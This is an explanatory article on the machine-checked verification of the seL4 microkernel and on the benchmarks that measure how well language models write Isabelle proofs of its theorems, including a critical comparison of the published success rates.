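# Machine-checked proofs written by language models for critical software such as the seL4 kernel

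## What it means to prove an operating-system kernel correct

Formal verification of software proves mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires for every possible input. When the proof is machine-checked, a computer confirms each step. The best-known large example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware on behalf of all other programs. In 2009 a group led from the Australian research institute NICTA completed a proof that seL4's C code follows its specification, the formal statement of what the kernel must do. Specialists wrote the proof by hand, which took about 20 person-years according to Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) in *seL4*. Language models can now write a growing share of such proofs, and judging their contribution requires knowing what a proof about a kernel consists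 of and why it takes so much work.

### Why start with the kernel

The processor gives the kernel unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in the kernel can crash or subvert everything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies the old rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults.

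A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum, with device drivers, file systems and network code running outside it as ordinary processes. It isolates those processes and controls the channels between them. To do this, seL4 lets a process access an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if the process holds a capability, which is an unforgeable token granting particular rights over that object.

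Critical software can then share a computer with untrusted software. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, flew with seL4 on its mission computer, which ran flight planning as well as Linux virtual machines running unverified code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that a team of professional attackers who started with full control of the Linux side could not break out of it or disturb the rest of the system. The same team had succeeded against baseline versions of the test vehicles. The paper treats this as a sign that the scenario is realistic, but says that it does not prove security.

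All of this depends on the isolation holding. Small size helps but doesn't guarantee it, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel-based systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. However, small size does make a complete mathematical argument about the code possible.

### Proof assistants, tactics and the proof checker

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs written by people or language models. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL; other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) writes that the human author supplies the strategy while the machine handles the formal detail and the mechanical search.

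The author states a theorem, and the proof assistant displays a proof state, which is the list of goals still to prove together with the assumptions available for each. The author then types a tactic, a command that transforms the proof state. A tactic might split a goal into two cases, simplify an equation, or prove a goal by arithmetic. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool selects facts from the library that look relevant, passes them with the current goal to automatic provers and, if one of those succeeds, rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle. An author who wants to postpone a proof can write "sorry", and Isabelle will accept the statement without proof. The seL4 team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, a date that the project still celebrates, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

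Tactics are ordinary software and may have bugs, but a design that goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s normally prevents them from producing a false theorem. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains this design; the "kernel" in the title is a proof checker. The proof assistant has a protected data type for theorems, and only the rules of inference can create values of that type. This small core is the proof checker, and all other code, however faulty, has to go through it to produce a theorem. The checker therefore applies the same rules whether a person, Sledgehammer or a language model chose the tactics.

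A proof checker can itself be wrong. Paulson recounts how Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the false proof. Experts disagree about how much a second checker adds. In 2009 Klein and colleagues cited Isabelle's ability to export proofs for independent checking as one reason to trust their result, but Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error the first had missed. Still, such an error would have to lie in a small, much-studied piece of code, and relying on that code is far better than relying on people to check 200,000 lines of argument by eye.

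### A Hoare triple by hand

Most statements in a program proof take the form of a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Here is a triple about a one-line program on whole numbers:

{x < 10}  x := x + 1  {x ≤ 10}

The rule for assignment works backwards. To find what must be true before the assignment, take the postcondition and replace x with the expression on the right-hand side, x + 1. The postcondition x ≤ 10 becomes x + 1 ≤ 10. After a tactic has applied this rule, the proof state no longer contains the program, only the arithmetic goal of showing x + 1 ≤ 10 from the assumption x < 10. A whole number below 10 is at most 9, so x + 1 is at most 10. The argument covers every x below 10, including negative numbers, while a test would cover one value at a time.

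If the precondition is weakened to x ≤ 10, the same tactic leaves the goal x + 1 ≤ 10 under the assumption x ≤ 10. That goal is false when x is 10, so no further tactic can close it. Much of the daily work of verification is examining a proof state like this one and deciding whether the program is wrong, the statement is wrong, or the proof is missing a fact.

The answer also depends on how one models the machine. If x is a natural number, x := x + 1 always leaves x greater than zero, but if x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, the result can be zero, because 4,294,967,295 + 1 wraps around to 0. seL4's specifications therefore use finite machine words almost everywhere.

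In the seL4 proofs, the preconditions and postconditions are mostly invariants, properties that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every back link in the scheduler's doubly linked list of threads must point to the right place. Klein and colleagues had more than 150 invariants, and about 80% of the properties they proved concern preserving them. Each invariant took a lot of work because the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves it. For the list invariant, this included operations that have nothing to do with the scheduler but might overwrite its list through a stray pointer.

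### The layers of the seL4 proof

Proving every interesting property directly on the C code would take far too much work. The team instead described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that the descriptions agree. The 2009 paper illustrates this with the scheduler.

The *abstract specification* is at the top. It defines the effect of every system call in terms of sets, lists and functions, without specifying how the kernel achieves it. For example, it contains no scheduling policy, so its scheduler can pick any runnable thread or the idle thread.

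The *executable specification* is a full design. The team wrote a prototype kernel in the functional programming language Haskell, ran it against a hardware simulator, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. In this specification, the scheduler searches the queue for each priority, from highest to lowest, and switches to the first runnable thread it finds.

The next layer down is the *C code*, which programmers wrote by hand from the Haskell version for speed. A translator reads it into Isabelle using a formal model of C in which memory is a function from addresses to bytes. For each use of a pointer, the translator generates an obligation to prove that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. In exchange, the programmers had to avoid some C features, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

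Refinement ties the layers together. A concrete description refines an abstract one if every behaviour of the concrete one is a behaviour that the abstract one allows. The standard way to prove this is forward simulation. One fixes a relation R that holds between a concrete state s and an abstract state σ when both represent the same situation, and then shows for every kind of step:

if R(s, σ) holds and the concrete kernel can move from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

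If the starting states also correspond, every run of the concrete kernel has a matching abstract run. Suppose that threads A and B are runnable, A has the higher priority, and thread D is waiting for a message. The executable specification switches to A. The abstract specification allows switching to A, switching to B or idling, so the step has a match. A design that switched to D would have no match, and the proof would fail. But a design that always preferred B or idled forever would pass, because the abstract specification does not include priorities. The assurance that seL4 runs A comes from the other refinement proof, between the C code and the executable specification.

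The team proved that the executable specification, M_E, refines the abstract specification, M_A, and that the C code, M_C, refines M_E. Refinement is transitive, so M_C refines M_A. This theorem is what people mean by the *functional correctness* of seL4. It is useful because any Hoare triple proved about the simple abstract specification also holds for the C code. The proof assumes that user programs can change anything within their reach in any way, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

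The refinement proof from executable to abstract specification excludes design errors. While working on it, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of them because of bugs, such as missing checks on user input or a side effect that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation. Coding errors are excluded by the second refinement proof, from C to executable specification. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification found 144 more. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that nobody had remembered to update. For example, one piece of code compared the value from the interrupt controller with NULL, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with 0xFF. Many of these bugs could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. If the assumptions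 of both proofs hold, including those about hardware, the kernel cannot follow a null pointer, overflow a buffer, crash or enter an infinite loop. Later work extended the proof from the C code to the compiled binary.

A cynic, as Klein and colleagues concede, might object that the code now has precisely the bugs of its specification. Their reply is that the abstract specification, in the same notation, is a third of the size of the C code and far easier to reason about. That is a fair reply, though it only lowers the chance of a bad specification. The security proofs, which came later, go further by showing that the specification has properties one would want of any isolating kernel:

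- Integrity: no program can change data without authority to write to it.
- Confidentiality: no program can learn information from another, directly or by inference, without authority to do so.

Another property, availability, means that nobody can take resources away without authority, and much of it follows from the integrity work. All of these properties are theorems about the abstract specification, and refinement transfers them to the code. Confidentiality needs some extra care in the transfer, as Klein and colleagues note. Where a specification leaves a choice open, an implementation could make that choice depend on a secret and still count as a refinement. The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover leaks through timing. The security theorems hold only for systems whose access rights satisfy certain conditions, which an engineer can check in Isabelle for a given system.

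### What it cost

Published figures for the size of the proof and the code vary, mostly because they count different things at different dates. The main 2009 paper gives 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly code and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The proof total includes libraries and generated proofs; the two refinement proofs alone take about 165,000 lines. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000" lines of proof for the same C code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, counts only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified, because the proof omitted 1,200 lines of boot code. Heiser, looking back in 2026, puts the C code at 8,500 lines.

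After 2009 the proofs grew much faster than the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reported about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The 2017 retrospective on trustworthy systems still reported about 10,000 lines of code, but over 600,000 lines of proofs. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reported more than a million lines of proof, and in March 2026 Heiser wrote of 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and "well over a million" lines of proof. The proofs grew because new properties, kernel features and processor architectures each needed their own proofs.

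The figures of 11, 20 and 25 person-years given for the seL4 effort are compatible because they cover different work. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools, libraries and a formal model of C that others could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. The Trustworthy Systems figure of 25 also includes design, documentation and implementation. Of the 11 person-years, 8 went into the step from abstract to executable specification, and four-fifths of that was spent on invariants. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6.

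The size of a change to the kernel does not predict how much work it takes to repair the proof. When the team added a system call that only bundled existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use tokens for answering a message, changed less than 5% of the code. But repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, because the new feature broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel.

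### Why larger systems cost disproportionately more

Matichuk and several seL4 researchers compared the size of each lemma's statement with the size of its proof in six Isabelle projects, four of them parts of the seL4 proof. They measured the statement by the number of distinct definitions it depends on, and the proof by the total number of lines needed to establish it, including supporting lemmas. Within each project the relation was quadratic, so a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof. For the seL4 invariants the fit was close, with an R² of 0.937 (1 would be a perfect fit). In a separate comparison, the hours people spent on a proof rose in proportion to its length. Together, the two results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

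Klein and colleagues say their results "suggest" a quadratic relationship, and they are careful not to call it a law. The constant of proportionality differed widely between projects. In most of them, the correlation was much weaker until the researchers discounted definitions that appear in a lemma's statement but never in its proof, which can be identified for certain only once the proof exists. They also had not shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a whole specification. A wider study by Jasmin Blanchette and others found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 Isabelle developments, although software verification was heavily represented among the best fits. The finding seems sound as a rule of thumb for projects like seL4, but it is not a sound formula for quoting a price.

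If effort does grow with the square of specification size, splitting the specification should reduce it. Let the effort for a specification of size n be c·n². Splitting it into k equal and independent parts gives k·c·(n/k)², or c·n²/k, so four parts would take a quarter of the effort. Heiser, who makes this calculation, calls it highly optimistic, since the parts need interfaces and the total specification grows. Splitting also helps little with a microkernel, whose few functions depend heavily on one another. It suits the components that run on top of seL4 better, because the kernel isolates them from one another and engineers can verify each separately.

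### Where the proofs stand in 2026

seL4's code and proofs have been open source since July 2014; the repository that holds the proofs is named l4v. A proof applies to a particular *configuration* of the kernel, meaning a processor architecture together with a set of build options, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* accordingly claims functional correctness for "all verified configurations". The original proof was for 32-bit Arm. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, dates functional correctness for 64-bit x86 to July 2018 and for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, to June 2020, with integrity and confidentiality on RISC-V following in 2021.

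Two results from 2026 fill the largest gaps. On 21 August, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. Functional correctness and integrity had already been proved there, so the main security proofs now cover that architecture too.

On 29 June the company had announced the first functional-correctness proof for the mixed-criticality configuration, on RISC-V. This version of seL4 lets an engineer strictly limit each task's processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves a slower but vital control loop enough time to meet its deadline. The feature required extensive changes to the kernel, and its proof took years. The first of the proof's two refinement steps dates from January 2022, and in March 2026 Heiser still expected the verification to finish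 in 2027. The proof also exposed faults, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) attributes some of that release's fixes to the mixed-criticality proofs.

At the end of October 2026, the seL4 Foundation listed no proof milestone later than the August one. Proofcraft is porting the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit Arm. In spring 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* listed a functional correctness proof but no security proofs for the 64-bit x86 version. Every completed proof is for a kernel running on a single processor core, and a version with a separate copy of seL4 on each core is in progress.

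## Turning seL4's proofs into test tasks for a model

The theorems in l4v, the repository of seL4's proofs, can serve as test tasks for a language model. Isabelle has already accepted proofs of these theorems, so a researcher can hide a human proof, ask the model for a new one and check it with Isabelle. The hard parts are choosing the theorems, deciding what the model may see, and checking thousands of attempts in a reasonable time.

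### From a proved theorem to a task

Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024), in *Selene*, built the first benchmark of this kind from seL4. Later teams vary the details but follow the same outline:

1. Pick a theorem from l4v.
2. Delete the human proof and keep the statement.
3. Give the model the statement, together with whatever definitions, earlier lemmas or example proofs the test allows.
4. Paste the model's proof under the statement and run Isabelle.
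5. Count a success if Isabelle reports no error, no goals remain, and the proof contains neither "sorry" nor "oops", a command that abandons a proof.

Marking doesn't compare the model's proof with the human one, so the model can find its own proof. A separate group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trained a proving model called AutoReal. They report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that about 94% of its accepted seL4 proofs differed from the human ones.

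### Why a check takes minutes, and how to shorten it

A theorem in l4v depends on definitions and lemmas in many other files, which depend on others in turn. *FVEL* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) traces these chains through 758 theory files, the source files in which Isabelle users write definitions and proofs. Just over half of the extracted lemmas are in files at an import depth of 78 or more, and the maximum depth is 156.

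Isabelle groups theory files into sessions. Once it has checked a session, it can save the result to disk for other sessions to load. But it builds each session as a unit, so checking a new proof of one lemma normally requires rebuilding the whole session. For Selene, Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would take tens of minutes per lemma. Their main experiment allowed up to five attempts at each of 340 theorems. At twenty minutes a check, 1,700 attempts would take one machine more than three weeks.

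Their solution, lemma isolation, splits the session in two at the theorem being tested. For example, l4v keeps the lemma `strengthen_Not` in the theory file `Untyped_AI`, part of a session named `AInvs`. Zhang and colleagues create a dependency session that contains every file `Untyped_AI` relies on, plus a copy of `Untyped_AI` that stops just before the lemma. Isabelle checks this session once and saves it. A second, small session contains only `strengthen_Not` and the model's proof. For each new attempt, Isabelle loads the saved session and checks the small one. The split also prevents circular proofs, because the model's proof cannot cite the lemma itself or anything proved after it.

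Zhang and colleagues write that an isolated check usually takes a few seconds, but their measured averages are 36 to 51 seconds, compared with 146 to 217 seconds for a check that resembles building from scratch. These averages include attempts that hit the ten-minute limit, so a typical check may have been much quicker. Isolation does not speed up steps that are slow in themselves. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* that a single step in the C refinement proof can take more than a minute.

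Extracting a theorem from its surroundings can also stop its proof from working. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the human proof through each isolated task before giving the task to a model, and they dropped the 45 of 405 sampled theorems that failed. He and colleagues, who used a different extraction of l4v, may have met the same problem later. Among 241 theorems that their system failed to prove, 23 led to a counterexample somewhere in the search. They suspect that the extraction had lost an assumption, leaving the model a false statement to prove. That is plausible, but a badly chosen tactic can also turn a true goal into a false one, so a counterexample in mid-search doesn't by itself show that the original theorem was false.

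### Four test sets from one repository

No test set covers all of l4v. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) counted about 66,900 theorem-style declarations in its copy. Lin and colleagues extracted 29,304 lemmas, and Selene's parser collected only 5,464.

Selene's pool is small partly because Zhang and colleagues left out every proof longer than 20 lines. They also excluded theorems stated inside Isabelle's constructs for sharing parameters and assumptions, because those constructs didn't work with lemma isolation. They sorted the rest by the length of the human proof: P1 for one line, P2 for two to six lines, and P3 for seven to twenty. An extra group, D, holds the 45 proofs in declarative style, which state intermediate goals. Nearly all seL4 proofs are procedural, listing tactics without stating those goals. After sampling, dropping broken tasks and setting aside 20 theorems as worked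 examples, the team had 340 theorems to score: 139 in P1, 104 in P2, 59 in P3 and 38 in D. In the basic test, the model received an instruction, five worked examples and the statement to prove, but no definitions.

FVELER, the dataset that accompanies FVEL, is used for both training and testing. To recover the proof states, which a procedural script leaves out, Lin and colleagues replayed the human proofs in Isabelle and stored the state at each of 201,498 steps. They divided the lemmas at random into training, validation and test sets, and kept three sessions (`SysInit`, `SysInitExamples` and `LibTest`) apart as a "test-hard" set. He and colleagues, who used the dataset for their experiments, report 29,125 theorems in all, with 1,077 in the test set and 852 in the test-hard set. These counts are slightly lower than those in the original paper. Lin and colleagues themselves mainly tested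 their models on collections of small C programs instead of seL4's theorems.

The name "test-hard" is misleading. Lin and colleagues say that its theorems lie deeper in the dependency graph, but they report an average depth of 31, against 74 in the ordinary test set. The human proofs are also shorter, averaging 5.5 steps against 7.2. These theorems differ from the ordinary test set in that FVELER's training data contains nothing from their sessions.

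For AutoReal, Zhang and colleagues tested every theorem in their chosen theories instead of sampling. They chose one theory from each of the l4v repository's ten proof categories, such as access control and C refinement, taking the first theory listed as important in the category's documentation. In one category the listed theories contained no theorems, so they used the theory file with the most theorems. The resulting test set has 660 theorems. This rule leaves little room for cherry-picking, but it makes the set uneven. The file on noninterference, part of the confidentiality proof, supplies 233 theorems, while two categories supply one each.

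In AutoReal's tests, the model received each statement along with the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to measure proof construction separately from the search for relevant facts. They excluded the proof steps of all tested theorems from the training data and allowed up to 256 attempts per theorem.

PROMISE, from April 2026, has the smallest set, with 223 theorems: 100 in P1, 100 in P2 and 23 in P3. Ahn and colleagues drew them from a general library and from proofs about invariants, access control, information flow and separation logic, a method for reasoning about separate parts of memory. None of the folders they name contains the refinement proofs, so the set is a poor guide to linking C code to its specification. They isolate each theorem much as Selene does, but their test for success is stricter. A proof must close its own goal,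 and Isabelle must then build the whole theory with that proof in place.

| Test set | Theorems scored | Selection | Context for the model | Budget per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | 340 | Random within groups by proof length, at most 20 lines | Five example proofs | One or five attempts |
| FVELER | 1,077, plus 852 "hard" | Random, plus three sessions kept out of training | Left to the user; He and colleagues supplied the current proof state | Left to the user |
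| AutoReal | 660 | All theorems in one theory from each of ten categories | Definitions and lemmas from the human proof | Up to 256 attempts |
| PROMISE | 223 | Mostly short proofs from several parts of l4v | Proof state, similar proof fragments, names of available lemmas | About 30 model queries on average |

### One task in full: swapping two capabilities

The theorem `cap_swap_valid_objs` comes from the invariant proofs about seL4's abstract specification. The operation `cap_swap` exchanges the capabilities in two slots. In outline, the theorem is this Hoare triple:

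{valid_objs, and each capability suits its new slot}  cap_swap  {valid_objs}

The invariant `valid_objs` rules out dangling pointers, which point to something that is no longer there. The other condition concerns thread control blocks, the kernel's records of its threads, and requires each capability to be valid in the slot it is about to enter. The statement means that if there are no dangling pointers before the swap, and each capability suits its new slot, there are none afterward.

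The human proof has three steps. The first uses the tactic `simp`, Isabelle's simplifier, to replace `cap_swap` with its definition, so the proof state shows the smaller operations inside it.

Most of the proof happens in the second step, which repeats two tactics until neither makes progress. One is `wp`, short for "weakest precondition", which moves backwards through the program, as the assignment rule does in the x := x + 1 example. It uses a set of lemmas about kernel operations, to which the author adds `set_cap_valid_objs`, a lemma about storing a capability. The other is `simp` again, which simplifies the conditions that `wp` produces. The author stops it from splitting every "if" into two cases, which would multiply the goals for no benefit. The last step, `done`, confirms that nothing remains to prove.

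This theorem is fairly easy by Selene's measure. He and colleagues gave it to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, with web search switched off. Both models recognised the seL4 setting and picked some relevant tactics, but neither produced a valid proof after about a minute of reasoning. They misused `wp` and cited lemmas that were not in the library. He and colleagues then gave the models Isabelle's error messages over several rounds of repair, but the new proofs also failed.

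He and colleagues give `hoare_seq_ext` as an example of a lemma that the models made up, but the Selene paper prints a human proof from seL4 that uses it twice. Most likely, the maintainers renamed or removed the lemma between versions of l4v, and the models had learned the older version. A test without a list of available lemmas therefore measures, in part, how well a model's training data match one snapshot of the repository. This matters because wrong names are a common cause of failure. In Selene's single-attempt test, they accounted for 38 of GPT-4's 81 failures on one-line theorems.

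### Tests from other verified systems code

Researchers have built similar tests from other software. FSCQ is a file system with a proof in Rocq that it behaves correctly even if the computer crashes mid-operation. In 2025, Jianxing Qin and others used its theorems to test models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to He and colleagues, the models reached 38% proof coverage. That is higher than GPT-4's overall result on Selene, but the two tests used different proof assistants, models and methods, so the gap doesn't show that file systems are easier to verify than operating-system kernels.

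The benchmark *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) uses proofs about machine code, a level below C. The proofs come from s2n-bignum, a library that Amazon Web Services uses for the large-number arithmetic in its cryptography. Experts wrote the library's routines in assembly language for Arm and x86 processors and proved them correct in HOL Light, another proof assistant. The benchmark turns these proofs into 2,284 tasks, of which 859 concern the functional correctness of whole routines. A typical task of this kind gives a precondition on registers and memory, and the prover must show that a specific sequence of instructions ends in a state with the right mathematical result. Human experts do this by cutting the program into segments and working out the effect of each one symbolically. The remaining tasks are supporting lemmas, for example about bit patterns or program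 states.

Rao and colleagues handle dependencies differently from Selene. The setup file for each task loads the earlier results but replaces their proofs with a placeholder that HOL Light accepts without checking, much like "sorry" in Isabelle. This is safe as long as the original proofs are sound, because only the model's proof is being tested. To catch a model that uses the same kind of placeholder, the test compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after the submission. It also rejects any answer that isn't a single valid expression, which prevents the model from adding extra commands.

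The human proofs take anywhere from milliseconds to several hours to check, so Rao and colleagues ran each one three times and set a separate time limit for each task, between two minutes and three hours. A single limit for all tasks would either reject correct but slow proofs or waste hours on hopeless ones.

GPT-5.3-Codex, with one attempt per task, proved 101 of the 2,284 theorems (4.4%) at medium reasoning effort and 121 (5.3%) at high effort. It proved none of the 859 functional-correctness theorems. Most answers never reached the proof checker because they did not compile as valid HOL Light tactics. Even at high effort, only 766 compiled, including just 48 for functional correctness.

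These figures come from a harsh test. The prompt contained only the statement and one worked example from elementary algebra, and the model could not look up definitions, see a proof state or run HOL Light. Rao and colleagues call the result an initial baseline. It does not estimate what the same model could do with access to the library and the proof assistant.

### Choices that move the score

The mix of short and long proofs can change a result more than anything else. With five attempts, GPT-4 proved about half of Selene's one-line theorems but only one of the 59 theorems in P3, so a different selection could have produced almost any average between those two rates. In practice, the published sets have more similar mixes. Reweighting GPT-4's results to match the proportions in PROMISE raises its average only from 27% to 29%.

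Proof length is also a rough measure of difficulty, since an expert who knows the library can pack a long argument into one line. The human author proved a theorem about memory faults with a single composite tactic that relied on specialised lemmas. The system of He and colleagues didn't use those lemmas and needed 29 steps.

How the builder separates training from test material matters because l4v is full of near-duplicates. Ahn and colleagues give the example of `akernel_invs` and `akernel_invs_det_ext`, whose statements differ in a single type and whose human proofs are identical word for word. When PROMISE had to prove the first, it excluded that theorem by name from its search for similar examples, and the top result was the second. PROMISE hides the lemma names in the examples it retrieves, so the model saw the proof's structure but not its full text. Reusing such a proof is useful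 in an engineer's daily work, but it is weak evidence that a model can prove something new. A random split like FVELER's can cause the same problem by placing one near-duplicate in the training set and the other in the test set.

Holding out whole sessions gives a stricter test. The smaller of the two models that He and colleagues trained scored about 14 percentage points lower on FVELER's hard set than on the ordinary one. Sledgehammer, with no model trained on FVELER, proved about 40% of each set. This result and the hard set's shorter human proofs suggest that the hard set is mainly unfamiliar and not much harder in itself.

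Context has an even larger effect. On one theory of 105 theorems, the trained AutoReal model proved 24 from the statement alone and 57 when it also had the facts used in the human proof. AutoReal's headline score also comes from tests that supplied these facts, but only someone who already has the proof can know exactly which facts it uses. In new verification work, an engineer or a search tool would have to find them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoReal does not automate this.

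More attempts raise the score too, with diminishing returns. AutoReal's success rate went from 37% with five attempts to 46% with 64 and 52% with 256. Gains from extra attempts are easy to confuse with gains from better feedback. On Selene's one-line theorems, GPT-4 improved from 42% to 53% when it could see Isabelle's error message and try again. Telling it to try again without the message brought it to 50%, so most of the gain came from retrying. Comparisons between systems also need to account for the number of attempts. PROMISE makes about 30 queries per theorem, while Selene's method normally stops at five attempts. When Ahn and colleagues gave their reimplementation of Selene's method 30 attempts with the same small model, its success on one-line theorems rose from 30% to 40%, still far below the 77% for PROMISE.

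Finally, the team building the test has to decide how to handle broken tasks. He et al. calculate their success rate over theorems that are "still valid" in their setup. The solved and unsolved theorems they report add up to 2,859, although the three sets they used contain 3,044. Leaving out the rest may be fair, since a model shouldn't lose marks for a statement damaged during extraction, but it makes the score depend on how the team identifies such cases. Selene and s2n-bignum-bench ran the human proofs through the same pipeline, which identifies most broken tasks before any model attempts them.

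## Reading the success rates

Published success rates for language models on seL4's theorems run from under 6% to almost 78%. These rates come from tests on different theorems with different budgets, so the table gives the theorems and budget for each. The 2024 results are outdated because their models are now several generations old.

| Published | System and model | Theorems | Method and budget | Proved |
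|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (history) | Selene, GPT-4 | 340 from Selene | Whole proof, one attempt | 70 (20.6%) |
| 2024 (history) | Selene, GPT-4 | 340 from Selene | Whole proof, five attempts | 92 (27.1%) |
| 2024 (history) | FVEL, trained 7B or 8B model | 1,077 from FVELER | Whole proof | 88 (8.2%) |
| February 2026 | AutoReal, trained 7B model | 660 from ten theories | Whole proof, 256 attempts | 341 (51.7%) |
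| April 2026 | PROMISE, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 223 from PROMISE | Step search, about 30 queries | 120 (53.8%) |
| April 2026 | PROMISE, GPT-3.5 | 200 of these, without P3 | Step search, about 30 queries | 125 (62.5%) |
| April 2026 | PROMISE, GPT-4.1 | 200 of these, without P3 | Step search, about 30 queries | 102 (51.0%) |
| July 2026 | Step search, trained Mistral-7B, with Sledgehammer | 2,792 from FVELER | Stated limit of two hours | 2,167 (77.6%) |
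| July 2026 | Sledgehammer alone | Same 2,792 | Stated limit of two hours | 1,124 (40.3%) |
| July 2026 | Selene's method rerun, GPT-4o | Same 2,792 | Stated limit of two hours | 156 (5.6%) |
| July 2026 | FVEL's method rerun, trained Mistral-7B | Same 2,792 | Stated limit of two hours | 219 (7.8%) |

The July 2026 rows come from work that He and colleagues presented at OSDI, an operating systems conference. The figure of 88 theorems proved by FVEL, Lin and colleagues' system, comes from the same work. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. "Trained" means the researchers trained the model further on seL4 proofs.

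Current AI may do better than these figures. The strongest general-purpose model in the table, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, and a small specialised model achieved the best score.

The Sledgehammer row is the most useful for judging the best score, 77.6%. Sledgehammer uses no large language model, and alone it proved more than half as many theorems as the full system. The language model and the search around it therefore added 37 percentage points. AutoReal and PROMISE have no Sledgehammer baseline on their own theorems, so a reader can't calculate this gain for them.

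### Checking the 77.6%

The headline rate holds up, but several of the numbers reported with it do not. He and colleagues count only theorems that are "still valid" in their setup, but don't say how many there are. If 2,167 proofs are 77.61% of the total, the total is 2,792, which also fits the counts for the four baselines and a smaller trained model. That leaves 625 theorems unproved, but the failure analysis lists 692. This mismatch appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

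One percentage in the results also looks wrong. For FVELER's ordinary test set, the paper gives 811 proofs and a success rate of 89.0%, which would mean the set has 911 theorems. Every other method's results imply about 990, which would make the success rate 82%.

The overall success rate changes little whichever count is right. With 692 failures, it would be 75.8%. Counting all 3,044 theorems in the three sets, including those left out as no longer valid, lowers it to 71.2%.

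The time limit matters more. The paper by He and colleagues gives a limit of 120 minutes for all methods, yet the average successful proof took 139.1 minutes. About 58% of the successes came within ten minutes and 81% within two hours, so nearly a fifth took longer than the stated limit. The paper does not explain why. With a strict two-hour cut-off, the system would have proved about 1,750 theorems, or 63% of the total. The overrun may not matter to someone planning to run such a system overnight, but it does matter in a comparison with a method that stopped at two hours.

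### Why scores from different sets don't compare

Selene's method shows that a success rate can fall sharply on a different set of theorems. GPT-4 proved 20.6% of Selene's theorems in one attempt, while a rerun with GPT-4o on FVELER reached 5.6%. FVELER is harder in some respects, since it includes proofs of more than 20 lines, which Selene left out, and its longest proof takes 963 steps.

But proof length cannot explain the whole drop. One-line proofs make up 41% of Selene, and one-step proofs make up the same share of FVELER. GPT-4 proved 42% of Selene's one-line theorems on its first attempt. At that rate, GPT-4o would have scored about 17% on FVELER even if it had failed every longer proof. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model, the prompts, or the way the theorems were extracted from the repository. FVEL's method, by contrast, gave similar results both times, with 8.2%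 on the ordinary test set in the original work and 9.5% in the rerun.

The part of the seL4 proof also matters. In AutoReal's tests, Zhang and colleagues report the following rates for the six theories with more than ten theorems:

| Part of the seL4 proof | Proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 89 of 123 | 72% |
| Access control | 47 of 84 | 56% |
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 57 of 105 | 54% |
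| Refinement from abstract to executable specification | 26 of 55 | 47% |
| Confidentiality | 101 of 233 | 43% |
| Refinement from executable specification to C | 13 of 46 | 28% |

The proofs about the actual C code have the lowest success rate. PROMISE's set contains no refinement proofs, so its 54% success rate with a 7B model is not evidence that it outperforms AutoReal, which reached 52%.

Chance also affects success rates more when the test set is small. With its 7B model, PROMISE proved 7 of the 23 theorems (30%) in its hardest group. If those 23 were a random sample of similar theorems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. For the 2,792 theorems of He and colleagues, the uncertainty is only about 1.5 points either way, so the problem with their sample is which theorems it contains.

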